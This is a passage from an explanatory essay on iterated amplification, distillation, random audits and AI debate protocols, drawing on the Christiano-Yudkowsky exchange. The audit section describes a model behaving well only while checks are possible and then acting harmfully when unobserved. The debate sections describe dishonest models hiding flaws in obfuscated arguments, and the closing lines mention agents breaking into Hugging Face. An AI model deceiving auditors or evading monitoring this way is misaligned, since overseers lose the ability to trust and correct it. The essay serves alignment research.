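The workers first wrote summaries for the model to imitate, then chose between pairs of summaries that the model had written. Comparisons seem to use people's time better once the model is fairly good. In tests of a smaller model on single passages, training on 10,000 written summaries and 10,000 comparisons worked better than training on 20,000 written summaries, even though each comparison took only a third as long as writing a summary. Training on comparisons could also distort the model's writing. At one point the model strongly favoured summaries that began by saying that somebody "reflects".

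To test the system, workers read 40 popular books published in 2020, too recent for the model to have seen. They gave 6 out of 7 to more than 5% of the best model's summaries, and 5 out of 7 to more than 15%. But on average, the model's summaries were much worse than people's, and they often read like lists of events. Whole-book summaries scored lower than the model's work on any single kind of task in the tree, because errors from every level ended up in them.

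Some of these errors came from the decomposition. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model saw only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. Ought's judges had the same difficulty with quotations from film reviews.

Training on the upper levels was disappointing. A model trained only on the first group of passages and their combined summary did about as well on whole books as one trained on all levels. Encouragingly, this means skills learned low in the tree carried over to the rest of it. But the last model trained on the full tree was noticeably worse than the one before, and Wu and colleagues had no good explanation and couldn't rule out a bug. They found that workers agreed less about which summary was better when the summaries they worked from were less coherent. Poor summaries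 at the lower levels therefore make it harder for people higher up to give the model clear feedback.

The project did not train one model to go directly from a book to its summary. Such a model would have had to read the whole book at once. It also wouldn't have saved much computation, because most of the tree's computation went into summarising the original passages. Distillation saves the most when most of a tree's computation goes into reasoning rather than processing the input text.

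More recently, Agrawal, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *EnsemW2S*, trained several weak models on problems that people can label, merged their predictions token by token, and trained a stronger model on the merged output. The stronger model improved both on problems like those in its training and on less familiar ones. But the weak models all work on the same question, so the result is only indirect evidence about distilling a tree, whose members work on different ones. The million-step puzzle run and the recursive language models described earlier do split the work, but they call their copies again for every new task instead of training a model to replace them.

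### What the trained model can lose

Small errors can grow from round to round. In the 2018 experiments, the model was always a little less accurate than the amplified system it copied. The amplified system was also a little less accurate at each level of difficulty than the model was at the level below. A permutation question needs two correct answers from the level below. If one in 1,000 of the simplest answers is wrong, errors are independent, and copying adds no new ones, accuracy is about 97% after five doublings, 36% after ten, and practically zero after twenty. The experiment covered only five doublings, so its success doesn't show that the loop would stay accurate for much longer.

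A long computation may also have no short equivalent for a model to learn. Some computations can be shortened. For example, repeating a permutation moves each item around a loop, so if the loop has five items, 63 steps lead to the same place as three. But suppose someone squares a number, keeps only the remainder after dividing by a huge number whose factors nobody knows, and repeats this a trillion times. Nobody knows how to get the result much faster than by doing all the steps in order. Members of a tree could do the steps one at a time, but a model that does a fixed amount of work per answer could at best guess the result.

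No training method can remove this limit entirely. EXP contains problems outside P, so no model that answers in polynomial time can match a perfect tree on every question. The model could take more steps by writing out its working, but that would make it slower. How much the limit matters depends on whether the questions people care about have shortcuts, which nobody knows in advance.

The most serious way the model could differ from the tree is in its aims. Zhu stresses that the trained model is a general learning system and that nothing forces it to think as the tree does. So even if every step in the tree was harmless, the steps inside the model may not be. Training compares only answers, so it would not rule out a model that behaves well merely to stay in use, like the traffic-forecasting program described earlier. Zhu lists preventing such models among the main open problems in Christiano's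 plan.

### Occasional thorough audits

Zhu replies in the FAQ that the amplified system should audit the model. A thorough audit is far too much work to do every time, so the system audits at random and imposes a very heavy penalty if it finds that the model was working against its operators. Zhu compares the model to a company that is honest about its accounts because an auditor might check every figure.

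Suppose a dishonest answer earns the model 1 point if it gets through and loses it 100 points if an auditor catches it. If the system audits 1% of answers and the audits never miss anything, the model loses an average of 0.01 points per dishonest answer. If the audits miss half of all dishonest answers, the model gains almost half a point per dishonest answer, and the penalty would have to rise to about 200 points to remove that gain. If the auditors can't recognise a kind of dishonesty at all, no penalty is large enough to deter it.

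So the approach depends on how well the auditors understand the model. Zhu concedes that the model's explanations may not match how it reached its answers. He expects honesty to be the easiest way to score well, because false explanations would contradict each other under detailed questioning. That seems plausible for simple lies, but less so for a capable model that has learned which explanations auditors accept. Auditors could judge the explanations more reliably if they could see what the model was computing, but Zhu counts that as another unsolved problem.

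The comparison with a company is also flawed because a company behaves well when its managers fear the penalty, while training changes a model until it does whatever scored well. If the model has other aims but behaves perfectly whenever an audit is possible, training won't correct those aims. The model could then wait until it could tell that nobody was checking, and do so much damage at once that the penalty would come too late. Audits therefore protect much better against frequent small misconduct than against a single large act. The teams that look for tempting situations might provoke such an act safely during training, but only if they can create situations that the model can't tell from real ones.

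### Checking one path through the tree

Debate provides a training signal without anyone having to run the tree or audit all of its work. Suppose a model states the position of the 20-disk puzzle after all 1,048,575 moves of a given strategy. It must also state the position halfway through. A second model disputes the answer and chooses the half that it says contains a mistake. The first model then states the position in the middle of that half, and they continue in the same way. After 20 rounds, they disagree about a single move, which a judge can check. The dispute has followed one path from the top of the tree to one member's task, and the judge does only that task.

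The original theory of debate allowed both models unlimited computing power, so it left open whether an honest model with limited computing power could win. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, proved that it can for a large class of problems. If a computation takes T steps, the honest model needs only slightly more than T steps, roughly T log T, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements the judge needs doesn't grow with T. In the simplest version, which allows cross-examination, the first model writes out the whole computation, the second points to one supposed mistake, and the judge checks only that part.

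People take part only in training, where they judge the disputed steps. Once the models are in use, the system accepts an answer if the second model raises no objection.

The proof assumes that the models can predict human judgements very accurately, and that the first model can write out a complete argument that people could check if they had time to read it all. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a very capable AI system might do useful computations for which no such argument exists.

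Human judgement also varies from person to person. Suppose a researcher asks whether caffeine helps students learn, and the first model leaves out a study because of a flaw in its methods. The model has to state how likely a person is to agree that the flaw exists, say 75%. If the second model objects, human raters look at the study, and the first model wins if close to 75% of them agree.

For this version, the theorem also requires that if the probability of every human answer shifts by at most δ, the probability of the final result shifts by at most Kδ, for some fairly small number K. The number of human judgements then grows with K² instead of with the length of the computation. Even when K = 1, the constants printed in the protocol require around 20 million judgements of the disputed step. Researchers rarely try to make the constants in such proofs small, and a computer-checked version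 of this proof uses different ones, but the theorem is far from giving a practical number of judgements for training.

### Flaws that neither side can find

Requiring a complete written argument protects against obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest model splits an easy question into impossibly hard pieces. The standard example uses the product of two large primes. A fast test shows that this number isn't prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors.

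Suppose the first model claims that the number is prime. It divides all the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Both models can detect that one of these claims is false, but neither can identify which. The second model can only pick a range at random, which the first then divides into ten smaller ones. If the number has 600 digits, the second model has to pick the right range about 300 times in a row, so it almost certainly ends up disputing a true claim and loses. This also happens outside mathematics, since such arguments emerged unprompted in earlier experiments on debate.

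In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, the first model, Alice, still splits her claim into subclaims, but the second, Bob, only has to estimate how likely each is to be true, rather than find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim and bets that Bob's estimate is too high or too low. The debate continues with that subclaim, and a human judges the last estimate.

In the example with factors, Bob gives each of the ten subclaims a 90% chance of being true. Suppose Alice picks a range at random, bets that Bob's estimate is too low, and can settle the bet immediately. She gains 0.1 points nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 points the other time, so on average she gains nothing. She can't profit from hiding the flaw because she doesn't know where it is either.

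According to the theorem, an honest Alice can win if she knows the answers to all the subquestions and her argument is stable, meaning that it doesn't depend too delicately on any of them. If Alice is dishonest, Bob can limit her gains without much more computing power than she has, even when her argument is unstable and neither of them can find the flaw. The protocol therefore rejects some true arguments to guard against false ones.

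An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing whenever each subanswer has at most a probability ε of changing. For example, if two thirds of all studies find that a drug works, that majority disappears when a quarter of the favourable studies turn out to be wrong, so ρ is 4. An earlier version of the paper defined stability differently, and its main theorem was wrong. Three researchers who later joined as authors found the error, and the July 2026 version corrects it.

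Even with the correction, deep arguments take a lot of computation. With d levels, the theorem guarantees an honest Alice an average of only 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ points, which is less than a four-millionth of a point for ρ = 4 and ten levels. Bob's errors have to be smaller than that, and the computation he needs grows with the square of the precision, so here it increases by a factor of more than 10¹³.

An ordinary program does badly by this measure. If Alice splits a run of T steps into two halves, her claim fails if either half is wrong, so ρ is 2. Repeated halving gives log₂ T levels, and Bob's bound grows at least as fast as T². Writing out the whole run would take less work. The protocol is more promising for arguments that combine many independent pieces of evidence, where a few errors wouldn't change the conclusion.

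Stability is close to the robustness that Chen and colleagues require when they check a single model. They point out that debate also assumes two models of equal ability, which may be hard to arrange. Their method needs neither an opponent nor robustness when the answers come from a database, because the checker can extend the database into a polynomial, which nobody can do with a person's judgement. A single query is then enough, at least against a model with limited computing power.

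## Whether such systems are worth building

Christiano and his critics agreed that his method was unfinished, and he accepted most of their list of unsolved problems. They disagreed about whether those problems were any easier than building safe AI from scratch. Much of the argument comes from one long exchange, *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* (2018), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky set out his objections and Christiano wrote replies between them.

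### What Christiano wanted to build

Christiano wanted an assistant that tries to help its operators and stays under their control. He did not aim for one that solves every problem they have. Zhu's FAQ compares this assistant to 1,000 competent people working together for ten years. Such a team could make progress on preventing nuclear war, for example, but could not guarantee success. The assistant might do similar work faster and more cheaply.

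The assistant doesn't need to share the values its operators would hold after long reflection. A very rough understanding of people is enough to know that they don't want to be killed or tricked. Beyond that, the assistant has to be competent and leave its operators in charge so that they can correct its mistakes.

The aim is also demanding because the assistant has to keep up with AI systems built without such care. The FAQ describes a scenario in which two countries in an AI arms race both build such assistants, which help them negotiate a treaty. In a worse version, the countries go to war and the winner sets up a world government. Zhu prefers even that to extinction, since people would still be in control.

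Wei Dai asked what happens if the assistant is much better at some kinds of work than others, for example excellent at engineering but poor at working out what people ought to value. Christiano accepted that moral progress might then fall behind other kinds of progress. He was aiming only for an AI system that could discuss this risk sensibly with people and act reasonably given its limits.

### Four ways to judge a proposal

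Hubinger's overview of 11 proposals judges each of them by four criteria:

- Outer alignment: if a model did exactly what its training rewards, would the result be good for people?
- Inner alignment: will training produce a model that really pursues that goal, rather than one with other aims that happens to score well?
- Training competitiveness: can developers train the model without falling far behind less careful rivals?
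- Performance competitiveness: can the finished model do the work as well as the rivals' models?

A proposal can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, an exact copy of a kind but slow-witted person might be perfectly aligned but uncompetitive. Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed to some extent on all four.

### Why not use a computer?

If somebody already knows a program that does what the users want, running it on a tree would make no sense. A person who applies one rule every ten seconds gets through 2,880 in an eight-hour day, and a laptop that applies a billion rules a second does the same work in about three microseconds. If nobody knows such a program, the ability to run any program doesn't help, because the members still have to find one.

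Yudkowsky made a more general version of this argument in a comment on the FAQ. If people know how to do something, he wrote, they know how to do it directly. To build an aeroplane, engineers had to understand aerodynamics rather than build birds and join them into larger and larger platforms. He thought that anyone who could check small steps of reasoning for properties that add up to a capable, corrigible whole would already know how to build a safe AI system without a tree.

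Christiano agreed that such a person would have solved the alignment problem, but not that she could build a competitive system. She might know which steps are safe without knowing which are effective, and her system could be hopelessly slow.

Christiano proposed training a fast model to approximate a slow algorithm, and Wei Dai asked why that training had to be iterated amplification. Dai argued that if the starting point is an algorithm rather than a person, engineers could use whatever approximation method suits it best, or use machine learning directly. Christiano answered that the method has to use the same techniques as the competition, such as deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network by trial and error. He knew of no other method that would do this, but he would have happily replaced his own if someone found one.

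The best reply to the point about the laptop is that the whole tree serves to define a good answer when there is no scoring program and no quick result from the real world, and nobody plans to run it. A defender of the approach wrote in the comments on the *Challenges* post that the full tree was never meant to be competitive. The members also make judgements that a laptop can't make by itself, such as whether a plan takes a choice away from the user.

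I find this a convincing answer to the objection about the resources required. It doesn't solve the other half of the problem, because the model can't learn good answers from the tree if the tree's members wouldn't find them.

### Could the members invent anything?

Yudkowsky tried to name something that a tree of copies couldn't do without running an AI program that none of the copies understood. He asked how copies of a bright person who knows only arithmetic could invent Hessian-free optimisation if each copy lived for one day, which is long enough to learn algebra.

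This method trains neural networks by taking account of how the slope of the error changes in different directions. It does so without writing out the full table of those changes, which would have a trillion entries for a network with a million adjustable numbers. Yudkowsky chose it because he knew of no everyday comparison that would explain it well enough for someone to use it in engineering. Acceleration gives people a feeling for second derivatives, but he could think of nothing similar for this method. Even if a comparison existed, someone who didn't know calculus would be very unlikely to come up with it.

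He also gave a reason why adding more copies might not help. AlphaGo, a predecessor of AlphaZero, learns from games whose rules determine who won. A different network might find better Go moves the longer it runs, but only up to a point. Someone could train a second network to jump straight to the state the first would reach after 100 passes, then continue from there and train again. But nothing outside the network measures whether its moves are improving, so the procedure only speeds up its progress to the point where it would have stopped improving anyway.

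Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as she likes. He didn't consider this a strong objection, because he expected people to reach good enough answers eventually, even if each had only a short time. He offered to test this with experiments, but first wanted Yudkowsky to say more exactly which tasks he expected to be impossible.

Two people in the comments tried to find where they disagreed. The more doubtful one accepted that 100,000 scientists who each think for a week, one after another, could probably match one scientist who thinks for a year, but didn't believe that ten million scientists with ten minutes each, or about 190 years of working time in total, could match one scientist with a week unless they acted as "human transistors". Ten minutes is too short to learn what others have found and then add to it, whereas a scientist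 with a week can spend a day or two catching up first.

The other commenter replied that members can divide the knowledge as well as the work. If a theory has two parts, a different member can be responsible for each, and a third can reason about the theory as whatever satisfies both. The relay programmers in Ought's experiment had ten minutes each and often spent that time catching up, which fits the doubter's guess. A test that gave each person a week would be more informative but would cost much more.

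### Whether good intentions carry over

Even if the members could invent such a method, they might not control how the system used it. Yudkowsky called the arrangement a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle in which a man who knows no Chinese follows written rules so that the room as a whole answers in Chinese. Yudkowsky argued that if the room understands things the man doesn't, the man has no way to make it order the food he likes from a Chinese menu.

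In the same way, members who don't understand Hessian-free optimisation can't tell whether the tree is using it for good or harm. Letting them break the rules when something seemed wrong wouldn't help much, because they wouldn't know when to do so. This is an objection to outer alignment, since even a perfect imitation of the tree would have the same problem.

Christiano still hoped that nothing in the tree would push it towards harm, and he accepted that the scheme fails if the tree can't become more capable without dangerous kinds of optimisation. He said the disagreement was about whether people can split up mental work, and he hoped to settle it by finding simple tasks on which the two sides' intuitions differed.

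Yudkowsky also doubted that members would stay corrigible as they became more intelligent. In his comment on the FAQ, he compared corrigibility to the belief that 51, which is 3 × 17, is prime. A superintelligent mind could hold that belief, but it would have to keep refusing to learn from any calculation that exposed the mistake, even while it improved itself in other ways. He thought lasting deference to someone else would be similarly unnatural, because almost any detailed way of thinking gives an agent reasons to stop deferring.

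He drew another argument from evolution, which selected for the spread of genes but produced people who mostly pursue other goals. In reply, a commenter on the *Challenges* post pointed out that evolution involved no deliberate effort to prevent this. Trainers can put a model in situations where the intended goal conflicts with other goals, or where the model seems to be unobserved. They can also use a system nearly as intelligent as the model to help train it. The commenter thought there was a reasonable chance that people could already breed docile superhumans with fairly basic methods. Dog breeding is weak evidence for this, because dogs are less intelligent than the people who breed them.

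### Copying a person exactly

Yudkowsky liked the idea of imitating people because it avoids a problem with training on results. Suppose someone trains an AI system to write programs that solve Rubik's Cube. It is easy to test whether a program solves the cube, but much harder to test whether it also does something else, such as using the computer's memory to send mobile phone signals. An exact imitation of a trustworthy person would not add anything like that, because the person wouldn't.

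But imitating someone exactly is harder than outperforming them. Beating the nineteenth-century Go master Shusaku would take less skill than playing so much like him that a scholar couldn't tell the difference. A person is much more intelligent than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. So Yudkowsky argued that a system able to imitate people exactly would already be superintelligent, and that its developers would need some other way to make it safe.

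If the imitation is inexact, safety depends on the kind of error. Yudkowsky thought that a copy of Christiano identical to him except for being five IQ points less intelligent would be fairly safe. But if we know only that people can't tell the copy from a human, it could be doing anything that people can't detect.

Christiano agreed that perfect imitation wasn't plausible and said he didn't rely on it. He relied instead on having the amplified system audit the model, and on separate methods for finding situations in which the model might fail badly. He called both hard problems and said he would be largely convinced his plan was doomed if either proved impossible.

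In the discussion of the FAQ, Yudkowsky predicted that trained models would have "squiggles", inputs that look ordinary but produce behaviour nobody intended. Known examples include images with tiny changes that fool a classifier. He expected powerful optimisation to find and exploit such inputs. Christiano replied that a model can make plenty of mistakes as long as people can recover from all of them, so it could leave a wide margin around anything irreversible.

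Another participant doubted that caution could be separated from the rest of the task in this way. If an AI system is helping to prevent a nuclear war, nearly every decision bears on whether a catastrophe happens. Voting on each decision won't help if the model makes many small mistakes in the same direction.

Christiano's case seems weakest on inner alignment. It depends on methods for examining a model, and he described those methods as goals for research. The rest of the scheme can't make up for their absence. Any other plan that relies on a large trained model has the same gap.

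### How much delay is affordable

Safety checks can also make a system too slow or too expensive. In an earlier conversation, Christiano suggested training a million different predictors, so that at least one would be honest, and testing them against real people wherever they disagreed. Yudkowsky estimated that this would take up to 14 million samples, each requiring a person to think for a day, and perhaps that many for each dishonest predictor. At $100 a day, 14 million samples would cost $1.4 billion.

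Christiano guessed that a small, fixed number of samples per dishonest predictor would be enough. But he had become pessimistic about the idea for other reasons, and he agreed that a system a million times slower than its rivals would be useless. He thought even a factor of ten was "almost totally doomed", whereas the conditions his critic Yudkowsky set for taking the scheme seriously allowed a system to be about 20 times slower.

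They also disagreed about engineering time. Yudkowsky thought the extra work needed for alignment would very plausibly add two years to a project. He did not expect six months of fixes to be enough for a complicated scheme in which models train other models. Christiano replied that researchers could first make many attempts on small systems, where failure would do little damage.

He compared the work to writing a cryptography library. The code takes a lot of effort to get right, but as computers get faster, people can keep their messages secure by running the same code with longer keys. He put the chance that alignment is this kind of task at more than one in three. He thought Yudkowsky was more than 90% sure that it isn't.

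Those estimates would matter a great deal to someone about to rely on such a system, but less to someone choosing what to research. A one-in-ten chance of success may be worth pursuing if the alternatives are no better.

### Compared with what?

Christiano thought that the alternatives had the same problems. Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was then studying the mathematical foundations of intelligent agents, including how they should make decisions and reason under uncertainty. Christiano expected this research to help a little but mostly to postpone the hard parts. He thought it might help more if people gave up large-scale machine learning, but he saw that as a very serious handicap. He wasn't sure that beating Google to advanced AI without large-scale machine learning would be any easier than proving that P and NP are different, one of the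 hardest open problems in computer science.

A commenter on the FAQ argued that a model that can stand in for a person's thinking must already be close to a working copy of a human mind. As another alternative, the commenter suggested that a trusted group of such copies, running at high speed, could stop other dangerous systems from appearing and decide what to do next. If so, the later rounds of amplification might be useful only for a short time. But this suggestion depends on faithful imitation even more than Christiano's plan does.

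Yudkowsky concluded that the scheme could produce a safe, powerful AI system only for someone who already had a safe superintelligence. He acknowledged that no one could use any MIRI paper to align such a system either. He was still excited about Christiano's thinking and recommended giving him as much money as he could use. Both men thought the research was worth doing, but they disagreed about how likely it was to lead to something people could safely build.

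### Where things stand

The experiments have been slow to settle anything. In a comment under the *Challenges* post, a defender of the approach predicted good demonstrations within one or two years if people could learn to split up tasks like inventing Hessian-free optimisation without acting as human transistors. When a reader asked about them two years later, none had appeared. The defender reported reasonable progress on easier physics questions, though much slower than hoped, and suggested checking again in another year.

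The later experiments don't pass Yudkowsky's test either. Researchers gave the strategy to the copies that made a million moves in the Tower of Hanoi, and summarising a book doesn't require inventing a method. Recursive language models come closer, because they determine how to split their own work. But language models' training data usually covers calculus and neural networks, so they start far ahead of a person who knows only arithmetic. This makes them more useful as members of a group, but also makes it harder to tell whether the group has discovered something or reproduced it from training data.

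Much of the theoretical work of 2025 and 2026 is about debate, or about checking a single model, rather than building a tree. The alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute, for example, has focused on which proofs about debate and similar protocols still hold when human judgement is a black box. This work keeps Christiano's idea that a person should have to judge only a small piece of a large argument, but it avoids the claim his critics doubted most, that the members of the tree can find the answer themselves. A model can find the answer by any method, provided it can then defend it in small steps.

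Decomposition seems better used to check a model's arguments than to invent them, since checking is often easier. Checking doesn't help when a model can't justify its answer in steps people understand, and these were also the hard cases for the tree.

AI companies already run large groups of cooperating agents for ordinary work. In 2018, using many copies looked like an extra burden that careful developers would take on and their rivals would avoid. If rivals use many copies anyway, the only extra burden is organising them so that people can follow their work, for example by keeping every message and limiting what each copy can see or do.

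The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face show that running many copies doesn't by itself give people this kind of control. Anyone who thinks Christiano's scheme is too risky to build still has to decide how to supervise the groups of agents companies already use.
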